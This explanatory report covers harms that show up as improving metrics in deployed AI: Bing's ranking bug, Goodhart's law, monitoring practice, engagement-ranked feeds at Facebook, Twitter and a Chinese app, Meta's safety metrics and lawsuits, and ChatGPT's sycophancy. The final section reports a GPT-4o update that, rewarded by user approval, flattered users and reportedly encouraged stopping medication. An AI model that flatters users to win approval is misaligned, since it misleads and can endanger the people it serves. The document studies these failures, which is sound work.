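# Monitoring deployed AI for harms that show up as improving metrics

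## How a harm can raise a deployed system's success metrics

Search engines, recommendation feeds, chatbots, credit scores and hospital risk models now use artificial intelligence (AI), and their operators judge them by a few numbers. A search company, for example, tracks queries and advertising revenue, while a lender tracks the share of its loans that default. These numbers are called success metrics or, in business, key performance indicators (KPIs). They are almost always proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure, such as whether people found what they were looking for or whether patients got better.

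Teams use a proxy metric because it usually moves with the real goal. When a system fails, the metric usually gets worse and somebody investigates. Some failures, however, harm the people the system serves while improving the metric. These are hard to monitor for because an improving metric doesn't prompt staff to investigate.

### The Bing ranking bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their metrics. The bug gave one group very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

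The long-term goals set by Bing's senior executives included raising query share (Bing's portion of all searches on all search engines) and revenue per search. The broken version beat the working one on both. More queries per user raise query share, and a 30% rise in revenue with a 10% rise in queries means roughly 18% more revenue per query.

Poor results forced people to search again, which added queries. They also made the advertisements beside them more relevant by comparison, so people clicked on more advertisements. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these short-term metrics tracked Bing's long-term goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose. They compare the effect to a shop raising its prices, which increases takings for a while before customers go elsewhere.

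To find out where the numbers went wrong, they broke the monthly count of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. "Distinct" means that the same query repeated within half an hour counts once.

Queries per session is hard to interpret, because a rise may mean that people have to work harder to find an answer, but a fall may mean that they gave up. Bing wants it to fall as long as the user finishes the task, and finished tasks are hard to identify from a log. Sessions per user is much easier to interpret, since satisfied people come back, and Bing made it a key part of the criterion it uses to judge experiments. An A/B test cannot measure users per month at all, because the experimenter decides how many users go into each group. The test therefore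 cannot show whether a worse search engine would eventually have fewer users. Kohavi and colleagues say they are assuming that a better experience brings in more users.

An invented example shows how the total can rise while the part that matters falls.

| Invented figures, per user per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 | 9.8 | −2% |
| Distinct queries per session | 2.0 | 2.25 | +12.5% |
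| Distinct queries in total | 20 | 22.05 | about +10% |

A team that watches only the bottom row will think it has done well. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that visits kept shrinking by 2% every month while each visit still took 2.25 queries. The monthly query total would not drop below its original 20 until the sixth month (10 × 0.98⁶ × 2.25 ≈ 19.9), so a two-week experiment would show a gain.

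Kohavi and colleagues concluded that a search engine should not judge experiments by distinct queries alone, or by revenue per user without other constraints. They saw the same problem when a search engine buys advertisements to attract visitors. It might naturally bid more for advertisements that lead to long sessions, but a long session may just mean that the visitor landed on a mediocre results page and got stuck there.

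Bing's bug was also easy to recognize, because the results were so bad that nobody who looked at them could have mistaken the change for an improvement. A subtler fault that added 1% to queries would have looked like an ordinary success, and nobody can know how many such faults a company has shipped.

### Four routes from a harm to a better number

Bing's extra queries illustrate the most direct route, in which the metric counts the harm itself as success. Another example is the share of an AI assistant's suggestions that users accept, which a product team can reasonably take as evidence that the suggestions are useful. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper that connects ethics measures to the hazards they signal, treats a high acceptance rate as a sign that users may be relying on the system too much. Both interpretations can be true of the same product, because the rate counts a suggestion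 that a programmer accepts unread the same as one the programmer checked first. Users' approval can mislead in the same way, as with the 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that encouraged users to stop taking their medication. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), OpenAI noticed the problem because enough people complained about it online. The logs in these cases contain every repeated query and every accepted suggestion, and the mistake is to treat more of them as better.

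A harm can also fall on people or periods that the metric leaves out. If 80 of a service's 100 users rate it 4 out of 5 and the other 20 rate it 1, the average is 3.4. If those 20 leave, the average rises to 4.0, though nobody's experience has improved. In the Bing case, the metric left out the period after the experiment, when customers would have drifted to a competitor. An organisation could generally collect the missing information if it paid for a longer study or contacted former customers.

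The third route is harder to deal with because the system's errors disappear from the record. Checking a prediction requires the ground truth, meaning the real outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient had the disease. A lender that turns away someone who would have repaid never observes the repayment, so its default rate can look excellent. Statisticians call this gap selective labels. Searching the records more carefully won't help, because a loan that was never made has no outcome to find.

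Finally, the system may change the outcome people use to judge it. If a hospital withholds treatment from patients a model predicts will do badly, they will tend to do badly, and the model will appear accurate. This kind of self-fulfilling prediction is perhaps the worst of the four, because it can occur even when the hospital has recorded every outcome correctly. Checking predictions against real outcomes is normally the best test available, but here the harm itself counts as evidence that the model works well.

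The routes can combine, as they did at Bing, where the extra queries counted as success and any loss of customers would have come later. It still matters which routes are involved, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, running an experiment for six months instead of two weeks might well expose a fall in visits, but a lender would learn nothing from the extra time about the applicants it refused.

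### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it for control. This idea became known as Goodhart's law, and in 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The slogan covers several different things. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted them into four mechanisms in 2018, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

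- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing the highest scorers partly selects for the difference between the two. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone has this problem.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which the correlation held, often with little warning.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal move together without the proxy causing the goal, so pushing up the proxy need not do anything for the goal.
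- Adversarial: somebody games the metric.

Bing's bug looks mostly causal. People who like a search engine use it more, so a high query count is normally some evidence of satisfaction. The bug raised the count another way, by forcing people to repeat their searches, which lowered their satisfaction.

Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody is trying to game a metric. The Bing bug was an accident, and nobody there was trying to raise queries by spoiling the results. But Microsoft has run thousands of experiments, and a company that keeps whatever raises its metric will keep harmful accidents along with real improvements.

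How bad this gets depends on how the proxy errs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does active harm. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Intuitively, if enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the options with the highest scores will tend to be the ones with enormous errors, and a search for the best score will find them. Companies seldom know the shape of that tail in advance. The largest gains therefore probably deserve the most suspicion, although people usually treat them as the least suspect.

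### What engineers usually monitor

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines post-deployment monitoring as any measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial working use. Engineers had good tools for this long before the current wave of AI. They track response times, error rates and availability, and an outage shows up within minutes.

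Systems that learn from data need more than this, because they can keep returning technically valid answers that are no longer any good. Engineers therefore also check for data drift, a change in the inputs from those the model learned on. They compare the distribution of incoming data with a reference sample and raise an alert if the two differ by more than some threshold. Where they have ground truth, they also calculate accuracy and raise an alert if it falls.

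All of these checks only catch a failure if it makes something slower, stranger or less accurate. A ranking algorithm can have a bug while pages load at normal speed and the same users ask the same questions. There is also no accuracy figure to fall unless somebody has recorded whether each user found what they wanted.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from outside academic publishing, many of them the websites of monitoring tools. The properties that came up most often were operational performance, input drift, safety, and prediction drift. Effects on the business and its users received less attention. Ten sources reported difficulty linking technical metrics to business outcomes, and only three offered anything to address it. None of the 94 covered the whole system, from data preparation to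 the setting in which people act on the output.

Naveed and colleagues found that fifteen sources reported trouble obtaining ground truth, and they describe the labels as delayed, missing, selectively observed or changed by corrective action. Selective observation hides a lender's errors, and corrective action is one way a system changes the result people later use to judge it. Practitioners run into these problems but tend to classify them as missing data, which makes them sound like an inconvenience rather than a way for harm to look like success.

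There is also little evidence that any of this monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. A review of publications cannot show what large companies do in private, and some may do considerably better.

Related research covers failures that leave the metrics looking normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for a failure during which every measure in place is indistinguishable from that of a healthy system. In one case that Bajaj cites, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were failures of this kind. That percentage is not a reliable estimate for deployed AI in general, because the incidents came from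 sources like court documents, regulatory filings and public post-mortems, which include only failures that came to light.

When a harm makes a metric rise instead of leaving it flat, the rise itself can be a warning. The Bing bug would not count as blindness under Bajaj's definition, since a healthy search engine's revenue per user plainly doesn't jump 30% from one week to the next. Someone only had to treat the unusual increase as a possible problem, but few people set alerts for unusually high revenue.

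### What NIST found about monitoring practice

NIST published Rao and colleagues' study as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. NIST AI 800-4 gives the total as over 250, although these figures add up to 216. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers, which produced six categories of monitoring.

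| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system's functions and capabilities continue to work as intended |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent level of service |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of outputs |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and guidelines |
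| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects, including effects on human flourishing |

Outages belong to the operational category, and drift and falling accuracy belong to functionality. A harm that improves a success metric is more likely to appear under human factors or large-scale impacts, if it appears at all. Rao and colleagues also limited their study to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, excluding broader social and economic indicators. That is a sensible way to keep a study manageable, but it leaves the monitoring blind to some of the people whom a success metric also omits.

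Human factors is also the category that Rao and colleagues suspect the field has neglected. It made up a larger share of what workshop attendees said than of what the papers covered, and it produced a wider range of unsolved problems than any other category. Rao and colleagues say only that this "could signal" that the area is relatively underexplored. Their caution is appropriate, because they worked from notes rather than recordings and invited experts are not a random sample of practitioners. Still, if the area were neglected, one would expect roughly this kind of gap between what practitioners worry about and what researchers publish.

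Attendees said that they knew too little about how people behave with AI systems, how that behaviour changes with use, and who the users are, which matters because the stakes differ when the users are children or doctors. Usage records do not establish what a person wanted. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to analyse conversations with its AI models, cannot definitively determine the intention behind a request. Asking people directly is also difficult because, as one attendee expected, most users would ignore automated pop-up surveys and only the unhappy would reply. Distinguishing a satisfied user who returns from a frustrated user who has to try again requires this information, because the two look much alike in a log of visits.

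Attendees said that AI makers and deployers lack requirements or incentives "to worry about harms to human stakeholders", and described a habit of moving fast and breaking things even in high-consequence domains. Vendors have little reason to build monitoring that customers will not pay for. Attendees also named Goodhart's law as a major challenge, even where an organisation has balanced its incentives carefully, along with the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get.

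The incentive problem should be worse for harms that raise success metrics than for other failures, although Rao and colleagues do not draw this distinction. Fixing an outage restores revenue, whereas fixing the Bing bug meant giving up a 30% increase in revenue per user. Investigating such a gain also costs money, and may show that the company should give the gain up. Microsoft had a selfish reason to fix the bug, because dissatisfied searchers can switch to a competitor. A rejected loan applicant or a hospital patient often has no comparable way to put pressure on the organisation, so its long-term self-interest may never lead it to correct the problem.

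## Recommender feeds: when engagement rises and users are worse off

A recommender feed is a stream of posts or videos that software picks for each user, such as the home screen of Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. The main success metric for most feeds is engagement, meaning how much people click, comment, share and watch, and how often they return. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video app that earns money from advertisements, virtual gifts and sales commissions, all of which depend on people using the app as much as possible.

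Unlike Bing, a feed may not lose the users it serves badly. Someone who watches videos until 3 a.m. and regrets it in the morning may well do the same the next night, and that person looks like a loyal customer in the logs.

### How a feed is ranked

Luo and colleagues set out the steps for the Chinese app, and other large feeds work in broadly the same way. When a user opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos down to several million candidates. It compares each candidate with the user's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the tastes it has inferred from past behaviour. From this it predicts what the user would do with each video, such as how long they would watch and whether they would like or share it. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

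score = (w₁ × predicted watch time) + (w₂ × chance of a like) + (w₃ × chance of a share) + …

The recommender sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone and repeats the process when the user has swiped through them. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day this way and watches 120 of them for five seconds or more.

Platforms differ in what they predict. Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 used ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and spending at least two minutes on a tweet, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

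The company chooses the weights, and changing them can reverse the order of two posts. The weights in the example below are the points Facebook gave to different interactions in 2018, as *The Wall Street Journal* later reported. The percentages are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 8% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 6% |
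| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Score | | 0.60 | 1.58 |

If every action had a weight of 1, the photo would rank higher, by 0.23 to 0.18. With the weights in the table, the political post ranks much higher, because annoyed people tend to write comments while mildly pleased people tend to press "like". The formula ignores why somebody commented, so a furious reply adds as much to the score as a warm one.

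Engineers then tune the weights with A/B tests. For example, they give one group of users a feed with a higher weight on comments and keep the change if engagement or retention rises. That group sees more posts like the one in the right-hand column, so it writes more comments. Engagement rises and the engineers keep the change, even if nobody involved wants an angrier feed.

Ranking by watch time similarly favours absorbing content. A person who means to go to sleep but watches one more video gives the system evidence that they want similar videos at that hour. Their behaviour is added to the training data, and the next night's feed is a little harder to stop watching.

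### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions" instead of passive reading and viewing. Zuckerberg presented this as a change for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Facebook had recognised that time spent was a poor proxy for well-being and was replacing it with one it thought was better.

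*The Wall Street Journal* reported on the effects of the change in September 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. Facebook's researchers had found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. One political party in Poland told Facebook that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. An internal memo described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The documents also gave a more self-interested motive for the change, which was to reverse a decline in comments and original posts.

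Staff proposed fixes, including one that would stop boosting posts that the system expected long chains of people to reshare. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in April 2020, an employee wrote that the company would not launch this change broadly if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the new engagement metric, which the company had introduced to protect users. Facebook did apply the change to political and health content, but elsewhere the effect on MSI was a reason to reject it.

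The best evidence on anger comes from Facebook's emoji reactions. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that Facebook had counted each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. Facebook had therefore tolerated the harm for about three years, although the extra weight wasn't needed to keep users active.

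These documents are limited evidence, because Haugen chose them and political parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own nastiness. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before the company existed. An experiment that academics ran with Meta (Facebook's parent company) during the 2020 US election gives this reply some support. Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that they had moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on Meta's platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. So ranking clearly changes what people see, but it is much more doubtful that it changes what they believe, at least over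 three months.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

A defender of engagement ranking can say that people comment on political arguments because they enjoy them. Testing this requires asking people, which Milli and colleagues did with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

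The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows a lot of angry accounts, an angry feed is partly a result of that choice, which the chronological list already reflects.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Sadness the author expressed | +0.22 |
| Anxiety the author expressed | +0.23 |
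| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents' side or other out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, even though Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that the same kind of ranking increases time spent on the platform. At least for politics, the engagement metric therefore did not match users' preferences.

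Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed. The researchers had expected it to make them happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms use A/B tests to find what keeps people coming back, and unhappy people presumably come back less. Testing for retention had evidently not filtered out content that made people feel bad.

The study covers only ten tweets per feed, at one point in time, from online survey workers who use Chrome. People may also say they want worthier material than they would actually read. Still, the researchers fixed their main hypotheses and analysis in advance, and a language model's ratings of the tweets agreed qualitatively with the readers' own. They also simulated ranking by stated preference, using a feed of the tweets users said they valued most. This feed contained less anger and hostility but possibly more of what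 users already agreed with, which would be a problem too.

### A campaign against late-night use that increased it

The Chinese app that Luo and colleagues studied tried to get users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the system added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues then compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 of the rest.

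Night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%.

Luo and colleagues estimate that the intervention made up about 0.25% of recommendations, or one of the 400 videos a user gets in a day. Even this overstates its size, because the boost delivered at most one video per person during the whole campaign. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders account for the entire difference in nighttime use between the groups, the people who received one because of the boost used the app 93% more at night than they otherwise would have.

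The effect also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the campaign accidentally changed the recommender's predictions about some users. The system had rarely shown these users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they would like them. The reminders produced that data, and the system used it to adjust the rest of their feed. Games, anime and sports then took up a larger share, while books and current affairs took up a smaller one. The categories that gained most were the ones that fans of celebrity content already tended to watch, as one would expect if the recommender had learned from the reminders.

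Other evidence for this mechanism is weaker. The theory predicts that the feed should change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also cannot rule out that the celebrities simply made people like the app more, although viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, stayed flat.

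The campaign began from the view that late-night use was bad for people, and by that standard it backfired. The experiment did not measure sleep or well-being, however, and Luo and colleagues may be right to suggest that users got a feed that matched their tastes better. Someone who watched only the app's central metric would have seen a 2% rise in use and quite possibly recommended more celebrity videos.

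### When more engagement means a better feed

Sometimes people watch more because the recommendations have got better. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment with about 8.56 million Netflix subscribers, run from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment.

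The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched by 0.21%. By themselves these figures would be as ambiguous as the Chinese app's. But subscribers also watched 1.3% more titles past the 15-, 30- and 45-minute marks (or to the end, if the title was shorter) and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. They relied more on the recommendations, which had shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. It looks as though Netflix had been showing some people famous programmes they didn't much want, and got better at finding programmes they wanted.

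The share of plays that earned a thumbs-up fell slightly, as did the share that lasted 30 minutes, so the average title was not a better match than before. Aridor and colleagues think this is because people who find more to watch also try more marginal titles, and their data show that match quality declines as a subscriber plays more titles.

The results call for some caution because everyone on the research team worked at Netflix. Netflix also trains its recommender partly on thumbs and viewing time, so those measures are not fully independent checks on it. The team did not ask subscribers whether they were glad to have watched more television. Even so, the natural reading is that the service improved a little, and a monitoring rule that treated every rise in engagement as harm would have blocked the improvement.

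A rise in engagement alone therefore doesn't show whether users are better off. At Netflix, the additional measures mostly moved in the same direction as viewing time, but on Twitter, users' own ratings of political tweets did not move in the same direction as engagement. The Chinese app did not measure whether its users were better off, so people can still disagree about what its 2% meant.

### Two safety metrics that looked better than the platform

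Social media companies also publish metrics of harm, which can mislead in much the same way as engagement. For years Facebook cited its "proactive rate" for hate speech, the share of the hate speech it acted on that its software had found before any user reported it. The rate excludes hate speech that Facebook never acted on, so its rise from about 24% in late 2017 to about 97% in 2021 doesn't show that Facebook was catching nearly all hate speech.

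Facebook's proactive rate is the percentage of removed hateful posts that its software found before users complained, so it leaves out the posts that Facebook missed. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts. Software finds 38, moderators remove two more after complaints, and 960 stay up. The proactive rate is 38 out of 40, or 95%, but Facebook has removed only 4% of the hate speech. If the company makes its complaint form harder to use, so that only one complaint succeeds, the proactive rate rises to 97% and one more hateful post stays up.

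Facebook's internal estimates were close to this invented case. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2021 that a Facebook team had estimated that the posts the company removed accounted for 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech, and 0.6% for content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. The paper also reported that Facebook had cut the time human reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made changes that reduced the number of complaints, and that this made its software look more successful than it was.

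Facebook replied that the removal figures were the wrong measure, because the company also shows borderline posts to fewer people. It preferred prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. By its estimate, hate speech made up about 0.05% of views in mid-2021, roughly half the level nine months earlier. The objection is fair, because prevalence counts what people actually see, including posts that the software missed. It is a much better metric than the proactive rate.

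The share of views that are of harmful posts can give a false impression of how many people have bad experiences. If 0.05% of views are of hateful posts, a user who sees 2,000 posts a week will see one hateful post a week on average. If hateful posts were spread randomly across views, about 63% of such users would see at least one in a given week (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

In 2021 Instagram surveyed about 238,000 users on their experiences over the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, about one in eight had received unwanted sexual advances. About a quarter of users under 16 had witnessed hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, sent findings of this kind to Meta's leaders that October and later testified about them to the US Senate.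 *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that users were 100 times more likely to say they had witnessed bullying in the past week than Meta's prevalence figures implied.

Meta answered that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things, and that it acts on both. The measures do differ, and arithmetic like that above explains some of the gap. Another part arises because a remark that humiliates a 14-year-old may break no rule, and an unwanted advance may arrive in a private message, which a sample of feed views would never include. The survey also has weaknesses, since people remember imperfectly and those with bad experiences may be more willing to answer. But a survey of teenagers seems the more natural place to start if the aim is to know whether they are having a bad time.

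### Project Mercury

A company can also test directly whether its product makes users feel worse, by paying some of them to stop using it. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta did this in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen, in a study called Project Mercury. The account comes from a filing by lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. The filing quotes internal documents as saying that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

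The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the work and internally attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher allegedly insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared keeping quiet about it to the conduct of tobacco companies. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company ended the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes.

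Stone also argued publicly that the study had failed to overcome expectation effects. Stone said that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up, which is not evidence of what Facebook does to anyone. The objection is serious because people know whether they have quit Facebook, whereas patients in a drug trial don't know who got the placebo. A week is also a short time, and self-reported mood is easily swayed.

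Published experiments have the same weakness but found effects in the same direction. In the largest, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Their emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with people who left for only one week. These small effects make the reported Mercury result believable, but less dramatic than the comparison with tobacco suggests. If the filing is accurate, the stronger criticism of Meta is that it had a measure of harm that conflicted with its success metric, and chose to stop measuring instead of running a better study.

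### The trials of 2026

Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing their products to addict children, which the companies deny. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) summarises their status at the end of October. In March, in the first case to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

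Most of the other leading cases have ended in settlements. The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with the two teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, and CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, also settled. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. A settlement this large shows that Meta took the legal risk seriously, but settlements are poor evidence on whether feeds cause depression, because no court decides the question.

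New Mexico stayed out of the states' deal and has won two cases against Meta. The larger award concerned what Facebook told the public, not how it designed its feed. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September a jury found 26 of 29 public statements about privacy, hate speech, violence and misinformation wilfully deceptive. A judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), Meta argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen the statements, relied on them or been harmed by them, and it is expected to appeal.

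The state's child safety case against Meta has more to do with engagement. A jury imposed a $375 million penalty in March, and in August a judge added $567 million to address harms to young people. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge found that Meta designed features to maximise engagement and time spent, particularly for teenagers. A diagram in an internal presentation from 2020 showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and then to less time spent.

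Meta had also measured some of the harms. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours likely to displace sleep. A 2019 test found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who behaved inappropriately towards children. Béjar testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including people whose interest is little girls. When a recommender makes such a connection, its metrics show a good match and more engagement.

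The court accepted that many things affect teenagers' mental health, including family, poverty and violence, but found that problematic social media use was one cause of the state's crisis. Its remedy directly limits the success metric, time spent. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the judge limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

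## Chatbots and agents: when approval and return visits reward bad behaviour

A chatbot's operator can count visits and time spent, as a feed's operator does, and can also ask people whether they liked each answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies and sometimes shows users two replies to choose between. These ratings can distinguish pleased users from angry ones, which a feed's count of comments cannot, but people tend to like answers that agree with them, whether or not the answers are right. Training a model to win their approval can therefore produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users even when this makes answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

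### How a thumbs-up becomes flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. As with a feed, the company has to choose how much weight to give each signal.

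Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for an opinion on a weak business plan. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and has a 90% chance. If approval makes up 30% of the total score and quality the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69, but if approval makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The order reverses at 40%, and an engineer could raise approval's share above that level without intending to make the model flatter anyone.

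In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons of pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected for training. A match with the user's existing views was one of the best predictors that people would prefer an answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

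OpenAI then tested the candidate model with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on what a malicious user might do with the model, rather than on whether the model flattered ordinary users.

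OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a small share of users. In its own account, OpenAI says only that these users seemed to like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that the test included several candidates and that a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

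OpenAI also had people talk to each new model and judge its manner, which staff called a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly, and the team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI's own account differs slightly, saying that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. In both accounts, managers gave the good metrics more weight than the testers' impression.

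The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

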